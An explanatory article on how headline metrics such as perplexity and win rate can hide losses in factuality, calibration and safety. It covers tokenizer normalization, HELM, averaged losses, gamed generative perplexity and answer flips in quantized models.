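# Why a single metric such as perplexity or win rate can mislead about factuality, latency, calibration and safety in language models

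## Perplexity, win rate and the comparison of two models

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools run on such models. Developers often replace one version of a model with another, and each time someone has to decide whether the new version is better. That decision usually depends mostly on one number, which we call the headline measure. We call any other number people check, such as an error rate or a waiting time, a secondary measure.

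Language models are often compared by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, or by win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Neither directly measures whether the answers are true, how long the user waits for them (latency), whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right (calibration), or whether it complies with harmful requests. A new version of a model can therefore improve on either measure while getting worse in any of these respects.

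### Predicting tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages are split into more tokens. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. After the phrase "so long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position, so a long answer takes many repetitions.

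Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. It picks up grammar, facts and some arithmetic because they help with prediction. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Specifically, it reduces the average negative logarithm of that probability. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale, computed on text that the developers kept out of training. It became the headline measure for pretraining because it tracks exactly what the training is meant to improve and needs no human graders.

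For a text of *n* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 1.386. Their average, 1.386, is the log-perplexity, and the exponential of that average, 4, is the perplexity. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/4 would score the same. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1, for a model that gives every token a probability of 1. Because perplexity depends on how many tokens the text is split into, Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that split text in the same way.

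Perplexity does not measure whether text is true. If the test text repeats a popular error, the model that assigns the error a higher probability gets the better score. Jurafsky and Martin make the corresponding point about training, which produces predictable and coherent text but has no way to enforce that the text is correct.

### Preference tuning and win rate

A pretrained model continues text, which does not always help the user. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further, first on instructions paired with suitable responses and then by preference tuning, which trains the model to produce answers that people or judge models prefer. A judge model is a language model that chooses the better of two answers in place of a person.

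Preference data relies on comparisons because nobody has a formula for a good answer. Someone who could never define a clear explanation can still point to the clearer of two. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this data as a proxy, needed because developers cannot write human preferences down as an exact quantity to optimize.

Once preferences supply the training signal, it is natural to measure the result in preferences too. Take ten prompts, have two models answer each, and show a judge both answers without the models' names. If the judge prefers the new model's answer six times and the old model's four times, the new model's win rate is 6/10, or 60%. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write the general quantity as an average over three draws:

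$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,P(\text{judge prefers } y \text{ to } y_0 \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer from the model under test and *y*₀ is an answer from its opponent. A model's win rate changes with the prompts, the opponent and the judge, so it is not a property of that model alone.

Zhang and Ranganath also give the best theoretical argument for using win rate. They set two requirements for any evaluation based on preferences. With only one prompt and one answer from each side, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. With many prompts and answers, each must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only win rate meets both requirements, apart from variants that rescale the preference probability without changing its order.

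The proof is about evaluations that rest on preference data and nothing else, so it settles less than it may seem to. It shows that win rate is the right summary of what judges prefer. Whether judges prefer the right things is a separate matter, and a judge who liked confident falsehoods would produce a perfectly valid win rate. Actual voters are better than that, though far from reliable. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied votes from LMArena, a public website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Among mathematical questions with a definite answer, where one chatbot was right and the other wrong, people picked the right one 74% of the time. (Two language models did the grading, and the study kept only the cases on which they agreed.)

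Developers also use headline measures to choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different moments in its training, and often keep the one that scores best. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They trained a small model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, checkpoints with lower perplexity were usually more accurate, and the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with the accuracy score. But on strings of 128 bits, the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities, so anyone choosing by perplexity would have rejected it.

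### Four ways a number can hide a loss

In the simplest case, a metric misleads because it does not measure the property of interest. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two models' answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote which. Clinicians also rated answers for harmlessness from −2 to +2, where −1 or lower meant a clinically meaningful failure. The most preferred of the 13 models failed in 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings, while the third most preferred failed in 5.0%. The models did not all face the same mix of cases, so these figures are not a fair ranking of their safety. They do show that a model can rank first in clinicians' preferences even when those clinicians also give it many failing ratings for harmlessness.

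A metric can also cover a property but hide a loss in it by averaging. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) examines financial language models compressed to save memory. One compression method, Wanda, preserved much of the models' ability to classify financial text, but they largely lost their ability to answer numerical questions. Perplexity gives one value per model, so it could not show this difference. To see such a loss, an evaluator has to break the results into slices, which are subsets of test cases that share a property, such as a language or a medical specialty. Slicing also reveals hidden strengths. In the LMArena votes, Jung and colleagues found none of the eight Claude models (made by Anthropic) in the overall top 20, but three of them in the top five for data processing and analysis. A firm choosing a model for that work from the overall ranking alone would have missed all three.

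A metric can miss a loss, but it is worse when the change that causes the loss also improves the score. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) gives an example in its comparison of systems that produce text in a small number of steps. There, a second model computes the perplexity of text that the first one wrote, whereas the calculation above scored a model on existing text. In one setting, a system called DiDi-Instruct had a perplexity 4.6 times better than its rival's, but its judged quality was no higher. Its outputs often repeated chunks of sensible sentences. A repeated chunk is easy to predict, so repetition can lower a text's perplexity while making it more tedious to read.

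Finally, the metric may itself have become the target of optimization. Zhang and Ranganath show that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference tuning, amounts to maximizing a rescaled win rate while keeping the model close to its starting point. For example, a team's judge model may slightly prefer bulleted lists. This hardly matters before training, when both models use lists about equally often. Preference tuning on that judge's verdicts will push the new model towards lists. If the same judge then grades the finished model, the win rate will rise, and some unknown part of the increase will come from formatting. Repetition, by contrast, distorts perplexity even when nobody has trained for it. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate for some forms of preference tuning, which is sensible if win rate is the goal. But the score used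 to choose a checkpoint is then a poor estimate of its quality, so the team should measure again with new prompts and preferably another judge.

### HELM: seven measures on the same tasks

The historical case for measuring several properties together is HELM, which Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, built at Stanford University. They complained that most benchmarks put accuracy first and left other properties to separate datasets of their own. One dataset might test question answering and another toxic language, so nobody could see whether a model paid for a gain in one with a loss in the other. HELM took 30 models and 16 core scenarios (each a task in a particular domain and language) and applied seven measures to the same scenarios wherever it could:

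- accuracy
- calibration
- robustness, meaning performance when the input contains such things as typing errors
- fairness, meaning performance when the dialect of the text or the group it mentions changes
- bias in how generated text represents social groups
- toxicity
- efficiency, which includes running time

HELM covered 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and measure. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common.

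Accuracy cannot reliably stand in for calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 answers a probability of 0.7, about 700 of them should be right. Liang and colleagues found that whether more accurate models are also better calibrated depends on the task. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, higher accuracy went with better calibration, at a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, higher accuracy went with larger calibration error, at a correlation above 0.85. Both are tests of common sense, so the relationship found on one task may not hold even on a similar one.

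Perplexity was also a poor stand-in for accuracy. HELM used bits per byte, a relative of log-perplexity that is easier to compare across models with different tokens. GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM had the lowest values, but the most accurate model on the core scenarios was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Liang and colleagues note that some of the models had trained on The Pile, one of the text collections in the test, and others had not. That probably made the relationship look messier than it is.

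Averages can hide differences between groups even when a benchmark reports seven measures, as HELM does. On a collection of tweets, OPT scored 1.506 bits per byte for White English and 2.114 for African American English, where lower is better. HELM also uses "win rate" in another sense, to mean how often a model beats other models on a measure across scenarios, with no judge choosing between answers. Its 2022 models are long obsolete, and the project is in maintenance mode from June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* documentation. The correlations HELM found between measures are therefore not a reliable guide to current systems. Evaluators still have to measure each property separately, because the relationship between two properties can reverse between similar tests.

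### Model A and Model B

The following example and its figures are invented. Model A is in service, and Model B, its preference-tuned successor, is the candidate to replace it. Judges preferred B's answer to A's in 1,120 of 2,000 comparisons, a win rate of 56%.

B's 56% win rate seems encouraging, but it is also what one would expect of a model trained to produce answers that judges prefer, and it does not show whether B's answers were more correct, more thorough or only better presented. The judges did not prefer B in the other 880 comparisons, which could be scattered at random or concentrated in one language or one kind of question. A confidence interval would show how far chance might have moved the figure, and the Bradley-Terry model, which turns paired comparisons into ratings, would help if there were more candidates, but neither would add information about properties the judges could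 not see. Anyone deciding whether B should replace A still lacks B's error rate, calibration, waiting times and record on harmful requests. They may also want guardrail measures, which are secondary measures that must not worsen by more than a limit set in advance.

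## Reading a difference in perplexity

People usually care about lower perplexity because they expect a model that predicts text better to also be better at tasks such as answering questions or writing code. This is often true of average performance across many tasks, but much less reliably true of any single task.

### Perplexity and benchmark scores

The best evidence in favour of perplexity comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, in which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models. They measured bits per character, a text's total negative log-probability (in base 2) divided by its number of characters. This is roughly the space each character would take up, on average, if the model were used to compress the text. They chose text to match each of three areas: recent web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code for programming, and mathematics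 papers for mathematical reasoning. Across 12 benchmarks, models that needed fewer bits scored higher, almost in a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93 between average bits per character and average score.

However, scores were typically about 3 percentage points above or below that line. The general-purpose models ranged from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters, and a strong correlation across that range is weak evidence about how two models with similar perplexities will compare. Someone choosing between successive versions of a model is usually comparing two that are this close, and the one with the slightly higher perplexity may well score better.

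The test text also has to suit the task. When Huang and colleagues compared scores on mathematics benchmarks with results on web pages, or scores on knowledge benchmarks with results on code, the correlation was much weaker. They also studied only base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, because a fine-tuned model is no longer optimized to predict arbitrary text. Model B in the invented comparison is preference-tuned, so a higher perplexity than Model A's on news articles would not by itself be a good reason to reject it.

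Perplexity has one advantage over benchmarks in that anyone can replace the test text with newer text. Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of their mathematics fit because of signs that the models had seen benchmark questions in training. For those models, which scored above the fitted line, perplexity was probably a better guide to ability than the benchmark scores.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as perplexity fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily to predict or showed no trend. Huang and colleagues reached a less sceptical conclusion partly because they deliberately picked well-trained models, whereas scaling experiments include small models that cannot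 yet do some of the tasks at all.

Changing the test text can reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using their scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models had better CoQA scores for a given perplexity when perplexity was measured on C4, but the C4 models had better scores when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

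*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, is more favourable to perplexity. It relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal perplexity, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). So perplexity should be a better guide when a team has changed a model's design than when it has changed the training data.

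This does not quite contradict the 39%. If equal perplexity goes with equal ability, a single curve links perplexity to the score on each task, but the score need not rise as perplexity falls. It may stay flat for a while, or even drop. A team therefore needs to see the curve for its own task before it treats a fall in perplexity as progress on that task.

### Different tokenizers

A tokenizer that cuts text into more pieces spreads the same total loss over more predictions and makes perplexity look lower. Taylor and McCoy corrected for this in a comparison of 18 models on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. If model B splits the text into *n*_B tokens and the reference tokenizer splits it into *n*_ref, then

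$$\text{normalized perplexity}_B = \text{perplexity}_B^{\,n_B/n_{\text{ref}}}$$

The formula keeps B's total loss on the text and divides it by the reference number of tokens instead of B's own. Taylor and McCoy used the Llama 3 tokenizer as the reference. Four of their models show how much can depend on the correction:

| Model | Tokens in the text | Raw perplexity | Normalized perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
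| Llama 3.1 8B | 288,768 | 6.404 | 6.404 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 299,008 | 6.256 | 6.676 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.740 | 4.899 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.104 | 4.989 |

Qwen has lower raw perplexity than Llama, and Mixtral has lower raw perplexity than Gemma, but both results reverse after normalization. Qwen's average loss per token is 1.834 and Llama's is 1.857. However, Qwen has about 10,000 more tokens to predict, so its total loss is about 548,000 against Llama's 536,000, which means Llama gave the whole text a higher probability. Normalization raises Mixtral's perplexity by 21.6%, the largest change among the 18 models.

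Bits per character solves the same problem, since the number of characters does not depend on the tokenizer. Neither correction helps if the models were given different amounts of preceding text. A model with more context has more information for predicting the next token, so Huang and colleagues gave every model the same window of 1,900 tokens. Two versions of one model usually share a tokenizer, so checking for tokenizer differences matters most when a team is considering another developer's model.

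### Accuracy and confidence

Even a fair comparison of perplexity mixes how often the model's first choice is right with how much probability it puts on that choice. Veličković and colleagues separate the two with a simplified test in which every question has two possible answers. The model is right on a share *a* of the questions and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 1 − *g*, which leaves *g* for the other one.

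When the model is right, the correct answer had a probability of 1 − *g*, so the loss is −ln(1 − *g*). When it is wrong, the correct answer had only *g*, so the loss is −ln *g*. Weighting the two cases by how often they happen gives

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -a\ln(1-g)-(1-a)\ln g$$

Suppose two models answer questions that each have two possible answers. The first is right 90% of the time and always 60% confident, so its log-perplexity is 0.9 × 0.511 + 0.1 × 0.916 = 0.551. The second is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident, so its log-perplexity is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500. Lower is better, so the second model scores better even though it is less accurate.

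The first model scores worse because it is underconfident. For any given accuracy, log-perplexity is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, so the first model, which gets 90% of its answers right, would have scored 0.325 at 90% confidence. Overconfidence also raises log-perplexity. At 99.9% confidence and the same accuracy, the model would score 0.692, almost the same as a model that always assigns 50% to each answer (0.693).

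Which model is better depends on how people will use it. If the system always gives the most probable answer, choosing the second model for its lower perplexity is a mistake, because the first is right more often (90% against 80%). If the system samples answers according to their probabilities, the second model is the better choice, because it gives the correct answer 68% of the time and the first only 58% (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). An evaluator who cares about correct answers should count them under the settings that users will get, and measure calibration separately.

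By the same formula, a model with 99.9% confidence would have to be right about 92.8% of the time to match the second model's 0.500. A model with that confidence that was right 90% of the time would be rejected, although it would make half as many errors as the second model. Real models are more confident on some questions than on others, so these figures illustrate the effect but cannot predict any particular comparison.

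### One wrong bit in a long copy

In the example above, confident errors raised perplexity. In a long text, however, an error can have little effect on it. Veličković and colleagues prove this for a copying task, in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to reproduce it. The proof covers decoder-only Transformers, the usual design for language models, with common ways of encoding position, and assumes that the model always writes the most probable next bit.

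Suppose a model can copy a certain string correctly and confidently, however long the string gets. If one bit of a long enough string is flipped, the model's output probabilities hardly change, by a 2025 theorem of Pasten and colleagues, because one bit is such a small part of the input. The model therefore writes out the original string again and gets the flipped bit wrong. That error adds a limited amount to the total loss, and log-perplexity is the total loss divided by the length. If the model gives the correct bit a probability of 0.1%, the loss on that bit is 6.9, which adds only 0.0007 to the log-perplexity over 10,000 bits. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the failed copies approaches zero as the strings get longer.

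Veličković and colleagues tested this with a small model of their own and with Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google. One string was all zeros, and the other was the same except that it ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, the models' chance of copying the second string correctly collapsed, while that string's log-perplexity moved closer to that of the first. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes ended its answer early.

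The theorem shows that such failures must exist for long enough inputs, but not how common they are or whether users' inputs will ever be that long. Still, some real tasks are like this one, such as copying an account number, where one wrong digit makes the result useless even if the average over the digits is good.

Their other experiment, on telling whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, concerns test data unlike the training data. On familiar lengths, low perplexity was strongly linked to accuracy. The correlation reversed on the 128-bit strings, where checkpoints with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint was also one of the most confident, so by the formula above, its remaining errors raised its perplexity sharply.

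This result comes from one small model on a task that Veličković and colleagues chose because its rule is simple but Transformers struggle to apply it to longer strings. It shows that the ranking can reverse, but not how often that happens with large models and ordinary text. The sensible precaution is to compute perplexity on text that resembles what users will send, including in length.

### Losses hidden by the average

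Averaging can hide much more than one wrong bit. In an invented example, a test text has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 are ordinary and ten carry facts, such as a date or the name of a drug. A new model reduces the loss on each ordinary token from 2.00 to 1.95 but raises the loss on each fact-bearing token from 1 to 4.

The old model's average loss is (990 × 2.00 + 10 × 1) / 1,000 = 1.990, which gives a perplexity of 7.32. The new model's average is (990 × 1.95 + 10 × 4) / 1,000 = 1.9705, which gives a better perplexity of 7.17. But a loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of 37% and a loss of 4 to a probability of 2%, so the new model is much less likely to produce the ten facts. Its perplexity still improves because the small reductions in loss on ordinary tokens add up to 49.5, while the increase in loss on the facts totals only 30.

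Perplexity can hide differences in how well models use long documents, because most words are easy to predict from the sentence around them and only a few depend on something many pages earlier. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compares LLaMA2, which could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, with models built for long texts. The models had comparable perplexities, although LLaMA2 could not have used the distant parts of a long text. Their perplexities also did not correspond to their results on most tasks that required understanding long texts.

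In 2025 Fang and colleagues proposed a repair called LongPPL, which computes perplexity only on the tokens that depend on distant context. To find them, a reference model predicts each token twice, once with everything that came before it and once with only a short stretch. In the version that *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses, a token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

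- The full context raises its log-probability by more than 2, which makes it at least 7.4 times as probable.
- Its log-probability with the full context is above −2, a probability of about 13.5%, so that tokens which remain hard to predict anyway do not count.

If *K* is the set of key tokens and |*K*| is their number, the score of the model under test is

$$\text{LongPPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

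This is the ordinary perplexity formula with most of the tokens left out. Key tokens make up 1.42% of the tokens in the 10,000 long documents that *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) uses, so a large change in how well a model predicts them would barely affect ordinary perplexity.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that LongPPL correlates well with results on long-context tasks, while ordinary perplexity does not. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of small architectural choices, finds that neither pretraining loss nor the loss in later training on long texts tracks long-context ability well. This is a reason to be careful about claiming that equal perplexity means equal ability across architectures.

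LongPPL averages over so few tokens that one badly predicted token can dominate the result. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores sometimes rose to extreme values. The method may not help at all on short texts. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares styles of written-out reasoning, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

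LongPPL also selects tokens by their dependence on distant text, not by whether they carry a fact. It would select the ten tokens in the invented example only if the document had stated those facts much earlier. For facts that the model has to know already, an evaluator can take a similar approach by marking the names, dates and quantities in the test text by hand and reporting the loss on them separately.

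*When Mean CE Fails* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, that a few tokens with very high loss can dominate the average. It recommends looking at the median and other percentiles of the loss per token. In the invented example, the median would fall from 2.00 to 1.95 and show none of the damage, while the average loss on the worst 1% of tokens would double from 2 to 4. The median alone is therefore no safer than the mean, but the whole distribution of losses would have shown the problem.

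### Better base models that fine-tune worse

Most people use language models that have been trained further after pretraining, and a base model with lower perplexity does not always lead to a better final model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and trained each of them to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction training, however, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its overall performance matched that of a model with half as much pretraining.

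To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. With longer pretraining, perplexity after the noise fell at first, then rose once this extra damage outweighed the benefit of more training. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and it produced the same pattern when the learning rate (the size of each training step) was fixed. Smaller steps could limit the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

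The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and whether it would appear with more is an open question. The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single training run in which the learning rate fell, which makes them harder to compare. The experiments with smaller models did not have this problem and still found the effect. A team choosing between two base models can avoid the question by fine-tuning both in the same way and comparing the results. This takes more work than comparing two perplexities, but it tests the models that users will get.

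### Perplexity of a model's own output

DiDi-Instruct achieved its very good generative perplexity by producing repetitive text. A second model, called the scorer, computes this measure. Researchers often use it to evaluate diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text at once instead of writing one token after another, because the exact probability that such a model gives to an existing text is usually too hard to compute.

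Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why the two measures behave so differently. Let *P* be the distribution of real text, *G* the distribution of text that the generating model writes, and *R* the model that computes the probabilities. *H* is entropy, a measure of how varied the texts are, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For texts of a fixed length, the expected total loss is

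$$\text{held-out text: } H(P)+D(P\,\|\,R)\qquad\qquad \text{generated text: } H(G)+D(G\,\|\,R)$$

On held-out text, *R* is the model under test and *H*(*P*) is the same for every model, so a lower score means the model is closer to real text. On generated text, the model under test is *G*, and *H*(*G*) depends on how varied its output is. *G*'s score can therefore fall either because its output matches the scorer's distribution more closely or because its output is less varied. A model that always produces the text the scorer rates most probable gets the lowest possible score, lower than a model that matches the scorer's distribution perfectly.

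To show that this matters in practice, Franca and Tong wrote programs that produce nonsense without any training. One repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. Its output had a generative perplexity of 19.6, compared with 20.7 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 17.1 for real web text. On another collection of text, a program that cycles through 64 tokens scored 29.4, far better than the real text's 56.9.

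Researchers often check for repetition by also reporting how varied the tokens are within each text. The 400-token program passed this check, scoring 5.93 against 5.48 for real text, even though it produces the same text every time. Measures that compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones did detect the problem. On one of these, MAUVE, where 1 is a perfect match, Plaid scored 0.896 and the program scored 0.004.

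Generated text can also be fluent and varied but false. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, with and without a privacy method that adds noise during training to limit what the model can learn from any one passage. They then had each version write articles from given titles. The private version's articles often had lower perplexity, but on science topics an automatic checker found support for only 53.6% of the claims in them on average, compared with 56.1% for the non-private version.

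That gap is small, and the checker agreed only moderately with human annotators about which claims had support. But the annotators, who worked on articles about AI, also found more unsupported claims in the private version's texts. Ramesh and colleagues also found individual texts with low perplexity and few supported claims, and others with high perplexity and many. The private version's own writing was often easier to predict, but when the models had to predict real articles that were new to GPT-J, its predictions were less certain, with probability spread over more possible next tokens.

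## Checking a compressed model whose perplexity has hardly changed

Developers often compress a finished model so that it fits on cheaper hardware, usually by quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. A model with 35 billion weights needs about 70 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it needs about 17.5 gigabytes and usually runs faster, but its weights have to be rounded. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a simple method takes a group of weights, places 16 evenly spaced values from the smallest weight to the largest, and rounds each weight to the nearest value. If the group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.117 becomes 0.10.

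Many people who run open models on their own machines use quantized versions, often made by someone other than the original developer. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, count over 200,000 files in one popular format on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Running a full benchmark suite on every candidate takes a lot of computation. Perplexity is the usual quick check because, as *Damage Predicts Recovery* points out, it needs no task labels.

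### Changed answers behind equal scores

A flip is a test question that one version of a model gets right and the other gets wrong. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the total score. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two versions that both score 75%, although 15% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. Two versions that both score 60% may get exactly the same questions right, or they may both be right on as few as 20% of all questions.

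*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) first described flips in compressed language models. It compared models quantized by six methods with their 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy rarely changed by more than about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. One 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model lost only 0.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while 8.3% of its answers flipped.

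Rounding errors correct almost as many answers as they spoil because, when a model is wrong, its first choice tends to have only a small lead over its second, so a small disturbance can change the answer. Before compression, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model got about 632 of every 1,000 MMLU questions right. One 4-bit method changed 32 of those right answers (5%) and 49 of the 368 wrong ones (13%). About 24 of the 49 changed to the right option, so the net loss was only 8 questions.

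Quantization also changes many of newer models' answers while barely changing their accuracy. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, simulated quantization of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. An 8-bit copy scored 49.5% against the original's 49.6% but gave a different answer to 5.0% of the questions. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8% and differed from the 8-bit copy on 15.8%. These percentages include changes from one wrong answer to another, so they are higher than flip rates would be.

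Flips do not prove that users will be worse off. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely resembles the intended task. To test longer answers, they had GPT-4 grade responses to 80 two-part prompts on a scale of ten. The original 70-billion-parameter model scored 7.43, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Some quantized versions of smaller models scored higher than their originals. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to noise in the grading, which may also account for part of the losses. They also read the answers and found clear errors. For example, a 4-bit version included books from 1954 in a list restricted to those published after 1980.

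### Divergence from the original model

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way as accuracy. If quantization halves the probability of one correct token from 50% to 25% and doubles that of another from 25% to 50%, perplexity stays the same. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence does not allow this cancellation, because it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. If the original gives token *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ and the compressed version gives it *q*ᵢ, the divergence at that position is

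$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The example, which has only two possible tokens at each position, gives divergences of 0.14 and 0.13. Evaluators average the divergence over many positions. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and the flip rate.

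They also created an extreme case of this cancellation by adding random noise to a Llama 2 model's log-probabilities. The noise was as likely to raise a value as to lower it, so the average hardly changed and perplexity stayed at 5.70. But with the strongest noise, the share of tokens in a test text that the model ranked first fell from 61.3% to 21.5%, and KL divergence rose to 5.67. When asked for a one-stanza poem, the noisy model still wrote fluently, but it began with an invented continuation of the request, about a haiku collection.

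This experiment is more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a simulation of quantization. Perplexity can stay fixed under such noise only if the altered probabilities are not rescaled to add up to 1. A working model's probabilities always add up to 1, and rescaling would have raised the perplexity. Dutta and colleagues call the noise an analogy. But they found that real quantization moved the log-probabilities of individual tokens up and down fairly symmetrically, so some cancellation happens in practice.

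### Choosing between near-original versions

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether KL divergence, which can detect changes that perplexity misses, is a good way to pick the best compressed version of a model. The study covered 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model. It compared each version's KL divergence, and the ratio of its perplexity to the original model's, with its average score on benchmarks of coding, instruction following, tool use, mathematics and other skills. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the average score, which should be strongly negative for a useful measure of damage.

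| Versions compared | KL divergence, Qwen | KL divergence, Devstral | Perplexity ratio, Qwen | Perplexity ratio, Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (28 and 41) | −0.72 | −0.86 | −0.68 | −0.87 |
| Near-original (17 and 16) | +0.00 | −0.24 | +0.09 | −0.25 |

Across all versions, both measures work well, mainly because they separate the badly damaged versions from the rest. But people usually choose between versions that are close to the original, and among those versions neither measure had a statistically significant relationship with the score.

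Nikolić and colleagues' definition of "near-original" is the weak point, because they set the cut-off on KL divergence so that the correlation below it was not significant, which partly builds the result into the definition. They therefore repeated the analysis on versions that kept at least 99% of the original's average score, and the correlations were still only −0.07 and −0.23. This check helps, but selecting versions with similar scores also tends to weaken a correlation. The samples are also small. For the near-original Devstral versions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.63 to +0.33, so a moderately useful ranking remains possible. The near-original Qwen versions all scored between 0.707 and 0.731, which left little difference in quality to detect.

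All four authors are affiliated with ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized models, including some of those in the test. One of ByteShape's models has the highest score of any Qwen version, although 15 of the other 16 near-original versions diverge less from the original. A finding that low divergence does not reliably indicate quality therefore suits the company. The paper lists the divergence and score of every version, so others can check the calculation.

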